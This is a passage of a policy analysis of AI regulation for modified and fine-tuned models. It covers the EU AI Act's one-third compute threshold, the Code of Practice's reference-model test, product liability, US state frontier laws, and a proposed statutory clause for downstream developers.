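Suppose one company trained a model with 2×10²⁵ FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 10²³ FLOP, or 0.5% of the original compute. The threshold is about 6.7×10²⁴ FLOP, so the modification would have to be about 67 times larger to reach it. The table compares this case with a smaller original model and shows what happens when the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute.

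| Original model | Can the modifier find out or estimate its training compute? | Line for becoming a provider | Does a modification of 10²³ FLOP cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10²⁵ FLOP, systemic risk | Yes | About 6.7×10²⁴ | No, it reaches 1.5% of the line |
| 2×10²⁵ FLOP, systemic risk | No | About 3.3×10²⁴ | No, it reaches 3% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, no systemic risk | Yes | About 3.3×10²³ | No, it reaches 30% |
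| 10²⁴ FLOP, no systemic risk | No | About 3.3×10²² | Yes, it is three times the line |

In the last row, the company becomes a provider only because the upstream developer did not disclose how much compute it used to train the original model. Withholding this figure can increase customers' legal duties, because the substitute threshold is usually lower than the true one. Most models in each class took more compute than the minimum for that class.

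A modifier can often estimate compute roughly by using the common approximation that training takes six operations per parameter per token of text. If the model in the first row has 200 billion parameters, its developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens, and the modification of 10²³ FLOP corresponds to about 83 billion tokens. The pesticide supplier might fine-tune on 10 million tokens, which would take about 0.00006% of the original compute. For ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out, so the threshold amounts to training on a third as much text as the original developer used, which hardly anyone does. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

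The Commission uses a proportion instead of a fixed amount because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same data. A fixed limit would treat two developers differently for doing the same thing to models of different sizes.

### What counts towards the third

For a model with systemic risk, the company has to count the compute it spent generating private training data, including data it threw away. If it generated 100 examples and trained on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. It does not have to count compute spent on testing the model or on failed experiments. For other models, it has to count only the compute that directly contributes to changing the weights.

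None of these rules applies to the consultancy's scaffolding, because it involves no training. The rules are less clear for a developer that merges two models. When the Commission estimates the total compute for a merged model, it includes the compute used to train the models being combined, but it doesn't explain whether the second model's training also counts as part of the modification. If it does, a hobbyist could exceed the threshold in an afternoon by merging two models.

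The Commission also doesn't explain whether successive modifications add up. Three companies might modify a model in turn, each using 20% of the original compute. Together they would have added 60%, but none would have exceeded the threshold alone. The earlier example in which three firms each added 1.4 units of risk raises the same problem.

The Commission also accepts compute estimates that are wrong by up to 30%. A modifier that estimates its share at 30% of the original compute therefore can't be sure whether it is above or below the threshold, particularly if the figure for the original compute is also an estimate.

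Customers who fine-tune through an API may not count as modifiers at all. The Commission explains in a footnote that it will decide case by case whether the customer or the original provider modified the model, and that control over the weights, which the pesticide supplier never has, may be an important factor. If the upstream company is legally the modifier, the fine-tuned version remains part of a model that the company already has to assess. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third threshold never applies to the original provider, whose later development of a model is always part of that model's lifecycle. This would put the duty on the party best able to test the fine-tuned version, though a footnote is weak support for a customer's position.

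### Can a smaller change be significant?

The legal test is whether a modification changes the model significantly, and compute is only an indicator of that. Modifications that use little compute can still have large effects. For example, a security company might use a tiny amount of compute to make a model much better at hacking, which would be a significant change in capability in the ordinary sense of the words.

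The European Commission has been inconsistent about the compute threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider. Its guidelines call the threshold "indicative" and require a case-by-case assessment. But in its online answers to questions about the guidelines, it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The law firm CMS gives a third version in *General-purpose AI models*, where a modifier becomes a provider if it crosses the threshold and also materially changes the model's generality or raises concerns about systemic risk.

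The guidelines themselves are the better authority. They leave open the possibility that a modification using little compute could make a company a provider, but they describe no such case. By contrast, their explanation of which models are general-purpose expressly allows exceptions both above and below the compute threshold. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that uses well below a third of the original model's training compute has little reason to expect the Commission to treat it as a provider.

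The Commission argues that a developer whose modification exceeds the threshold should have its own systemic-risk duties because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification changes the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The provider already has to assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, so it may have to consider what ordinary fine-tuning does to its safeguards. This division is sensible for a hosted model, but it leaves a gap when somebody makes a smaller modification to downloaded weights, because the Act gives that person no duty under Article 55.

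### Which duties cover only the modification?

Recital 109 limits what a modifier has to do once it becomes a provider. In the wording on the page *Recital 109*, its obligations "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning", for example by adding information about the changes and new training data to the existing documentation. The guidelines apply this to each duty in Article 53:

- The documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model has to cover only the modification.
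- The copyright policy and the summary of training content have to cover only the data used in the modification.

A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights and certain other information public is exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

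The guidelines put no such limit on the systemic-risk duties. If a modifier becomes the provider of a model that already had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission and comply with the obligations for such models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* interprets this as requiring full compliance.

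The better reading is that the modifier of a model with systemic risk has to assess the whole modified model, which is a total-risk test. One can argue for a narrower reading that covers only the changes. Recital 109 refers to the obligations of providers of general-purpose models, and models with systemic risk are a subset of these. The Commission's online answers also describe a significant modifier's duties as documenting its changes, with no exception for systemic risk. But the recital's only example concerns paperwork, which a company can easily divide into old and new parts. Risk is harder to divide, since a change may be dangerous only in combination with what the original model could already do. The guidelines also justify the modifier's systemic-risk duties by the difference between the two models' risks.

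When a modifier notifies the Commission, it can dispute the classification by arguing that its model lacks capabilities comparable to those of the most advanced models. This argument can release the company from Article 55 if the Commission accepts it, but the company has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind it later change substantially. The company can't escape classification by pointing to filters or refusals, because the Commission regards these as ways to mitigate a systemic risk that still exists. They can only help the company comply with Article 55.

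### The "similarly safe or safer" test

Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool written by independent experts, and expects this chapter to be relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Following the Code does not give companies the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following official European standards. But the Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce a signatory's fines in recognition of the commitments it has carried out.

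The Code's general rule about changes is close to Williams and colleagues' idea of a material change to the safety case. A company sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training, new tools or a change in how people use the model, has materially undermined this justification. Without such grounds, the earlier justification stands. If the company's own change triggers the update, the company must finish the new assessment before it releases the changed version.

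The Code also lets a company benefit from an assessment of a different model. The company first needs a safe reference model, which has to meet three conditions for the systemic risk in question:

1. The model has been through the Code's full process of risk assessment and mitigation, with the conclusion that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication can also qualify.
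2. The company has sufficient visibility into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and the tools and access it has. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three more:

1. The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
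2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks have to be at least state of the art. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

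The company must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. If the new model passes, the company doesn't have to commission an independent external evaluation for that risk before release. If it passes for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company also doesn't have to make the regular six-monthly updates to its Model Report. It still has to identify the risks and justify its use of the test. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

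These conditions resemble the first steps of the procedure for staying within an upstream safety case, but they are stricter about test results. The security firm's model stayed within the upstream limit for hacking ability but scored well above the original, so it would almost certainly fail the Code's comparison for cyberattacks. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so the firm might still rely on it when assessing the risk of biological weapons, if its training hadn't affected the model's biology scores or weakened its refusals.

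### Could a modifier use the test for another company's model?

The conditions don't require the reference model to be the company's own, so a modifier could use the test if it had enough information about the original. The weights alone may not be enough, since they don't show which filters the original developer relied on or how it decided that the risk was acceptable. An API customer would need even more information. The original developer could provide it in confidence, but the Code doesn't entitle a modifier to it.

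The original developer must also have completed the process, unless the model predates the Code. Neither Alibaba nor Meta, whose models have enormous numbers of derivatives, appears on the Commission's list of signatories. Developers who build on one of Alibaba's newer Qwen models may therefore have no Model Report to cite. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral are signatories, so their customers are more likely to have one.

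The larger problem is that few modifiers would find the test useful. Below the one-third threshold, a downstream developer normally has no systemic-risk duty, so it needs no help meeting one. Above the threshold, the Commission expects the modified model to present significantly different systemic risk, so the model is unlikely to pass a test of similarity. The test might suit a company that used a lot of compute to teach a model new languages without making it more dangerous. It was not designed for the thousands of smaller developers the reliance proposal is meant to help, though a legislature could adopt its conditions for them.

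### Enforcement and changes in 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

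The one-third threshold appears to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's dates are probably wrong, since the summary describes the 2025 compute criterion.

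The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* notes that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk is under review, and one of the substitute lines for modifiers depends on that threshold. If the EU raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, that line would rise to about 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP, more than the training compute of the model in the worked example. The Commission has also committed to reviewing the guidelines as soon as experience or technology makes this necessary.

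### Changing what a system is for

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or critical infrastructure. A system is the finished application, and the model is one component of it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists some duties of a high-risk system's provider, including managing risks, keeping logs, checking data quality and providing for human oversight.

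Article 25 transfers these duties to another company in three situations. The first two, given in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, are putting its own name on an existing high-risk system and substantially modifying one that remains high-risk. The third is changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 7* gives the example of using a general chatbot for recruitment or credit scoring.

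Because this rule doesn't depend on compute, a recruitment agency could take on all the duties of a provider without training anything, just by writing a page of standing instructions that makes a general chatbot rank job applicants. A company that removes a model's refusals to chemical weapons requests and publishes the result may have none of these duties if it uses little compute and its product is not in a high-risk category. The agency's duties are reasonable, because ranking applicants can do serious harm, but the Act regulates how modifiers use a model far more strictly than what they do to its general safeguards.

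A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. A substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the legal requirements. A provider can therefore plan certain changes in advance and assess them once, much as a drug company can agree on a protocol with the FDA. If the original provider has assessed a particular type of fine-tuning by its customers, a customer that stays within that plan has a good argument that its modification is not substantial. This is the closest the Act comes to the reliance proposal.

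*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Mayer Brown explains that a system in service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though some public authorities are treated differently. An otherwise exempt recruitment tool could therefore lose its exemption if someone significantly changes its design.

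### A right to upstream information

Article 53 entitles downstream companies to some of the information they need to rely on upstream work. The provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build AI systems on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The Commission's list of this information includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration instructions, and training data sources.

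The documentation for the AI Office must include evaluation results, but they are not on that list. The regulator can therefore obtain evidence that the security firm would need but has no clear right to see. Trade secrets further limit what providers must share, and most open-source providers are exempt from this duty altogether. The duty is also owed to companies that intend to build the model into a system, which may not include someone who only fine-tunes a model and publishes the weights.

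A company that turns a general system into a high-risk one has a stronger claim to the original provider's help. Freshfields explains that the provider must cooperate closely and supply the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Upstream companies have a good reason to exclude high-risk uses. Under draft guidelines that Mayer Brown summarises, the law may treat a system as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding those uses. The exclusion protects the provider from the duties of a high-risk provider and from having to help anyone who ignores it. The recruitment agency would then have all the duties of a provider and no right under this provision to the information it needs. Article 25 separately requires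 a high-risk provider and its suppliers, including suppliers of general-purpose models, to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider will get. A small agency may still find it hard to negotiate such an agreement with a frontier developer.

A downstream company that builds AI systems can also complain to the AI Office if it thinks a model provider has broken the law. This might help a company whose supplier refuses to provide the documentation, but it is a slow way to find out whether a fine-tuned model is safe to release.

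### Liability for modified products

Alongside the AI Act's preventive requirements, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) governs who pays when a defective product causes harm. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss.

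Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as its manufacturer. If product safety law already defines a substantial modification for that product, the same definition applies. Otherwise the modification has to meet two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
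2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk.

The first condition closely resembles a test of whether the upstream safety case still covers a modified model. If the upstream developer foresaw a type of fine-tuning and assessed its risks, fine-tuning of that type is not a substantial modification under this definition. This gives a downstream developer a financial reason to ask what the upstream assessment covered and to stay within it.

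The words "outside the manufacturer's control" matter just as much. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. An upstream company that sells fine-tuning presumably consents to it, so the company may remain liable for the result. If its terms forbid customers to weaken the safeguards, it will argue that it never consented to a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. A court would then have to decide whether consent to the fine-tuning includes consent to its accidental effects.

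A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. A company that replaced a vehicle's brakes could use this defence if the steering was faulty. The defence would also help the consultancy if its scaffolding worked properly and the model itself was defective. It is much less useful to a company that fine-tunes a model, because the company can seldom show that its training left any part of the model unaffected. Test results from before and after the fine-tuning would be the best available evidence.

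In many cases, a downstream company will be liable whether or not its modification was substantial. The pesticide supplier sells a finished product under its own name, so it is the manufacturer of that product, and the language model is a component. If both companies are liable, the injured farmer can claim the full amount from either. Staying within the upstream safety case would not be a complete defence, because liability depends on whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

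The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects most hobbyists who publish modified models. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product can still be liable for that product, and it has no commercial supplier upstream to share the cost. It is also uncertain whether a file of weights is a product in its own right, since it does nothing until someone runs it.

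Hacker and Holweg examine the AI Act and liability law together and propose a taxonomy that matches different technical modifications to different compliance burdens. This is better than reading the AI Act alone, because a company that fine-tunes a model with 0.5% of the original compute may have no duties as a model provider and still have to pay damages when the model injures someone.

### Fine-tuning under US state laws

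California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

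On the most natural reading of the statute, fine-tuning makes a company a frontier developer only if the company itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use" to train the model. A start-up that adds 10²³ operations to somebody else's model of 2×10²⁶ has used only its own 10²³. If the rule about counting later fine-tuning covered anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model, a student who fine-tuned a large open model would have to publish a transparency report, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

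For a model trained with 2×10²⁶ operations, the EU threshold would be about 6.7×10²⁵, so a modifier would become a provider under EU law before California's SB 53 applied to it. Neither law covers ordinary fine-tuning. SB 53 may still help downstream developers, because the upstream company has to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. If the company is large enough, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments. A downstream developer could use this information to begin checking whether the upstream safety argument covers its product.

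New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered some developers who train a new model on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation, if they spent more than $5 million on computing. Amendments in 2026 largely aligned the law's definitions with California's, so it too is aimed at companies that train frontier models. Illinois has enacted its own frontier law, SB 315, and a company that modifies models there has to check that law's definition of a developer separately.

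An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with modified models much more directly. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned one of these using at least 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have had the full duties of a developer. That compute threshold is 30% of the bill's threshold for an original model, close to the fraction the Commission later chose.

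The bill called copies of a covered model that fell below this line "covered model derivatives." These included unmodified copies, copies with less fine-tuning or other changes made after training, and copies combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both its model and these derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests addressed later modifications.

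SB 1047 would have placed responsibility for ordinary fine-tuning on the upstream developer. Developers of open models objected that they could not control what others did with the weights, and the bill partly allowed for this by requiring a developer to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled. Newsom objected instead that a law based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 still uses a compute threshold but has no equivalent category of derivatives.

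The UK has no statute on frontier models, so a company that modifies one there has to comply only with general law, such as data protection and product safety rules, and the requirements of its industry's regulator.

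## How should the obligations be drafted?

Under current laws, most people who modify a model have no duty to check whether they have made it more dangerous. A legislature that wanted to close this gap would first have to choose whom to bind. It could put the duty on companies that train models, on those that modify them, on any sufficiently large developer, or on whoever uses a model for something risky. Or it could create no new duties and leave the matter to guidance and the courts.

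### Whom should the law bind?

Binding only upstream developers would keep the regulator's job manageable because there are few of them. Williams and colleagues note that several already monitor their customers or test their models with agent scaffolding, so a law could start from existing practice. Some risks are also easier to reduce in the original model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that might reproduce sensitive training data. Preventing this once in the model is more reliable than relying on every company that builds an agent to add its own safeguard.

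The usual objection is that upstream developers cannot control what others do with their models. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, compares them to artists and carmakers. If artists had to pay for any harm caused by works others derived from theirs, few would release anything. The law does not usually make a carmaker responsible for preventing a suicide bomber from using its cars. Howell expects AI developers with similar duties to keep tight control of their models and stop sharing them openly.

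This is a good argument against making upstream developers liable for everything others do. It is weaker against the narrower duty Williams and colleagues recommend, to anticipate dangerous modifications and guard against them where feasible. A carmaker cannot stop a bomber, but it has to allow for ordinary bad driving. Upstream developers also differ in how much control they have. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the upstream company typically supplies the computing power as well as the model, and *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out that it earns money from both. Such a company can hardly claim to have no control, though one that has released its weights can truthfully say so, even if the release was its own choice.

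Under an upstream-only law, the regulator still cannot act directly against a start-up that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model. Direct duties on downstream developers would fill this gap and make clear to well-meaning developers what they must do. A simple duty such as registration would also show the regulator who these developers are. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that the businesses that deploy a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, but customise it for the settings where harm occurs. This is a reason to involve them without asking too much of them. Williams and colleagues also worry that driving out start-ups would leave the market more concentrated.

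Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large companies instead of particular models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous year on developing broadly capable AI, or plans to spend that much this year. They argue that training compute has become a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Some risks also come from a company's activities as a whole. A company might own a capable agent that has no secret information about biological threats and a weaker model that has some, and the two could be dangerous together.

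This approach would leave out nearly every downstream developer. Even a bank that spent more than $1 billion adapting other companies' models might not count, because the sample clause concerns the development of models with broad, human-like abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good answer for such models. The proposal would therefore treat downstream modification much as an upstream-only law would. One of their ideas would still help with large companies that release many fine-tuned versions. The regulator could require regular reports on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies the company has found across all its versions, instead of deciding whether each version is a new model.

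Laws that regulate how AI is used would cover the recruitment agency that turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such laws can be even more burdensome than laws that regulate models. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. Its definition was so broad that a business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Use-based rules are also a poor way to prevent catastrophic misuse, because a developer who removes a model's refusals and publishes the weights has not used the model for anything, and people who later misuse it will not comply with the rules.

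The least intrusive option is to combine voluntary guidance with tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Guidance needs no new legislation, can serve as a trial for later rules, and might help a small firm press its supplier for information. Courts might also consult it when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. Tort law covers dangers that nobody thought to list in a statute, and it imposes costs only after harm occurs. But Williams and colleagues point out that victims will struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model, and that the law develops slowly. Tort law would also do little to deter a small firm from risking a disaster that would cost far more than the firm could pay.

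Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both kinds of developer and making any duties on upstream developers cover downstream modification. Policymakers would then investigate whether modified models were involved in reported harms, and add downstream duties only if enough harm occurred despite the other measures. This order is sensible for frequent, moderate harms. But for catastrophes, the first convincing evidence might be the catastrophe itself, so tests showing that modified models have become dangerous should also be grounds for adding them. Investigators also need to know whether a model had been modified, which is seldom recorded today, so a light record-keeping duty should come early. Without it, the evidence for or against further duties may never appear.

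### Which modifications should trigger a duty?

If a legislature binds downstream developers, it needs a scope trigger, the condition that brings a developer under the duty. Williams and colleagues want a trigger that tracks risk well, is easy to measure and hard to game, and does not cover too many people, but none of the main candidates meets all four criteria.

| Trigger | Accuracy | Cost of checking | Ease of evasion |
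|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for the modification | Poor, because it misses cheap removal of refusals and most scaffolding | Usually low | Fairly easy: stop just below the threshold or restructure the training |
| Size of the firm | Poor, because small firms can make dangerous changes | Very low | Fairly easy: divide the firm, unless the law counts the parts together |
| Type of change, such as fine-tuning | Mixed, because the same technique can be harmless or dangerous | Low | Moderate: use a technique that is not on the list |
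| Knowingly altered safeguards | Good for deliberate removal, but misses accidents and new abilities | Low for the firm, higher for a regulator that has to prove knowledge | Easy for a firm that avoids testing |
| Departure from the safety case's limits | Best, if the safety case is sound | High, because somebody has to test the modified model | Harder, though a firm might report only its best results |

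A compute trigger would exempt almost everyone who modifies a model. Williams and colleagues suggest that policymakers might initially set it at 10% of the threshold that brings original models under the law, to avoid expanding the regime too far. If that threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, a modification would need 10²⁴ FLOP to trigger the obligations. The pesticide supplier that fine-tunes a 200-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens uses about 1.2×10¹⁹ FLOP, some 80,000 times less. Compute can also be hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count training that failed and was restarted from an earlier point. If two US states answered differently, one could regulate a model that the other exempted.

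The trigger for knowingly altered safeguards would catch the worst conduct and burden everyone else little, but a firm can avoid it by not checking what its changes did. Harmless training data may have made the pesticide supplier's model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, but if the supplier never tests for this, it has not knowingly altered anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar objection to laws that apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, because such laws give developers a reason not to look for them. A legislature could reduce this problem by covering what a developer should have known and by specifying a short refusal test that every developer should run.

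Departure from the limits of the upstream safety case is the most accurate trigger, since those limits concern what made the original model safe. But it is circular, because a firm has to assess its model to find out whether an assessment is required. The security firm needed 800 hacking tasks to show that its model was within the limits. If staying within them had exempted it from testing, it would have done most of the work before learning that it was exempt. A firm that skipped the tests could claim the exemption in good faith even if its model was outside the limits.

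Proxies that are easy to measure would partly solve the problem. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers might use general capability benchmarks that many of them already run, though these could miss a sharp improvement in hacking. The upstream developer could also list changes that it has already shown to be safe. The better solution is to give everyone who modifies a regulated model and supplies it to others the same general duty, and to use the limits only to decide how much work is needed to meet it. A developer whose change is on the upstream list could finish in an hour, while the security firm would have to run its tests.

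### Williams and colleagues' decision chart

Williams and colleagues combine several triggers in a chart with three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the downstream developer has no duties.
2. Has the developer intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way? If so, it has duties.
3. If not, does it have other reasons to believe that the modification could have made the risk unacceptable? If so, it has duties. If not, it has none.

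To help with the third question, regulators could list warning signs, such as an explicit warning from the upstream developer, a significant improvement on tasks in a high-risk field, or a large amount of compute. The table applies the chart to five developers.

| Developer | Regulated original? | Knowingly altered safeguards? | Other reason for suspicion? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide supplier that has not tested its model's refusals | Yes | No | No | No duties |
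| The same supplier after the host reports that refusals have weakened | Yes | Arguably, if it keeps selling the model | Yes | Duties |
| Security firm whose model has become better at hacking | Yes | No | Probably | Probably duties |
| Hobbyist who removes refusals and publishes the weights | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Duties |
| Start-up that makes a small, unregulated model dangerously good at chemistry | No | – | – | No duties |

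A developer subject to these duties would have to register with the authority and explain which model it modified, how it modified it, and what it intends to do with the result. It would also have to demonstrate that the risk is acceptable, either by showing that its changes have not made the risk unacceptable or by reducing the risk.

The chart's advantages are that it leaves upstream developers accountable, starts with a small group, and is harder to game than a single numerical threshold. Williams and colleagues left the gap in the table's last row deliberately, because they want downstream duties to reinforce existing law, not extend it to models that nobody regulates, though they acknowledge elsewhere that a less advanced model could become dangerous if somebody improved it enough. The first row is more worrying, since the supplier has no duties because it did not test. Williams and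 colleagues accept that general criteria leave this judgment to the developer, and consider the flexibility necessary because modifications vary widely.

The chart also needs a rule for models that are modified more than once. For example, a developer might fine-tune an Unsloth build of a regulated model, and the build's maker may have no duties. "The original model" should mean the first regulated model in the series of modifications. If it meant the version the developer downloaded, one harmless intermediate step could exempt every later version from the law.

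### An illustrative clause

The following clause builds on the chart but puts everyone who modifies a regulated model under one general duty. In it, "covered model" means any model for which the law requires a safety case, and any version derived from it. "Modify" means to make a lasting change to a model's weights, tools, scaffolding or safeguards.

1. Anyone who develops or modifies a covered model, and then supplies it or uses it in a business, must assess the risks that it poses and mitigate any unacceptable risk. The regulator sets the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.
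2. A person who modifies a covered model may rely on another developer's safety case for the risks that the case addresses if:
   - an independent reviewer whom the regulator accepts has found the case sound
   - the person can show that the version they supply or use is within the limits of the case
   - the person has no reason to believe that this version poses an unacceptable risk.
3. The person must record which version they started from, what they changed, and every test they ran, with the results. They must keep the record for five years, show it to the regulator on request, and give a copy to anyone who receives the modified weights.
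4. Reliance ends when the upstream developer or the regulator gives notice of a change or error that affects the modified version. The person then has 30 days to show compliance again or withdraw the version as far as possible. The regulator may shorten this period if the danger is urgent.
5. The regulator must provide a short form and free tests for individuals and small firms, who may use them as evidence that they are within the limits. This option is not available to anyone who has knowingly weakened a safeguard.

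The first paragraph holds upstream and downstream developers to the same principle, so nobody can avoid the duty by disputing which of the two they are. It also applies the total-risk test. The second paragraph keeps this manageable by letting a downstream developer rely on the upstream safety case for everything it has not affected. Somebody who only types questions into a chatbot has no duty, because they make no lasting change to the model.

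Each condition for reliance addresses a different failure. Independent review reduces the chance that thousands of developers will repeat one company's mistake. The condition about limits refers to the version the developer supplies or uses, so the security firm could not test one version and sell another. The last condition covers dangers the upstream developer never considered. If the pesticide supplier knows its model gives bad advice about mixing two products, it must deal with the problem even if the model is within every stated limit. A firm that does not meet all the conditions has not necessarily broken the law. It can write a supplementary case or reduce the risk in some other way.

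The record has to include failed tests so that a firm cannot hide them, and it has to be passed on with the weights so that the next developer knows how much of the buffer remains. The duty to keep records doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, so it is not circular. A legislature that wanted to follow Williams and colleagues' cautious order could bring this paragraph into force first and wait for evidence before applying the others to downstream developers.

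The 30 days in the fourth paragraph are a compromise. The security firm would probably need longer to write a good supplementary case, but in the meantime it would be selling a product whose safety argument was known to be doubtful. The change must affect the modified version because a notice about a trivial software update should not end anyone's reliance. The words "as far as possible" are included because nobody can recall published weights.

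The fifth paragraph makes compliance cheaper for small firms without letting them release anything more dangerous. It does not exempt them completely, which would have been simpler, because firm size is a poor measure of risk. A hobbyist working alone can remove a model's refusals. Free tests will not be enough when a model is close to a limit. Somebody will still have to pay for hundreds of tasks, and for hosted models that should usually be the upstream company that sells the fine-tuning.

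### Which parts should be principles?

Schuett and colleagues propose several questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be. A specific rule is more suitable if people understand the risk well, know which behaviour reduces it and need legal certainty. Schuett and colleagues also ask who should fill in the details. A requirement that needs frequent updates should come from a body that can update it easily, provided that the body has the expertise and its incentives match the public interest.

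| Part of the clause | Form | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and mitigate unacceptable risk | Principle | The regulator, by setting the risk threshold |
| Stay within the limits of the safety case | Principle in the statute, with specific limits in each case | The upstream developer, subject to independent review |
| No reason to believe the risk is unacceptable | Principle | The regulator, by publishing warning signs |
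| Keep and pass on records | Rule | The legislature |
| Stop relying after a notice | Rule for the deadline, principle for whether a change matters | The legislature and the regulator |
| Short form and tests for small firms | Rule | The regulator |

Record-keeping can be a rule because everyone knows what a record is, and Schuett and colleagues think lawmakers could already specify what information developers must report. The statute should not specify a score on a hacking test, since the test might be obsolete before the law takes effect. Schuett and colleagues think even standards bodies should set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, and leave the choice of safeguards open. For example, the security firm can meet a 5% limit on compliance with criminal requests by retraining or by a method that nobody has invented yet.

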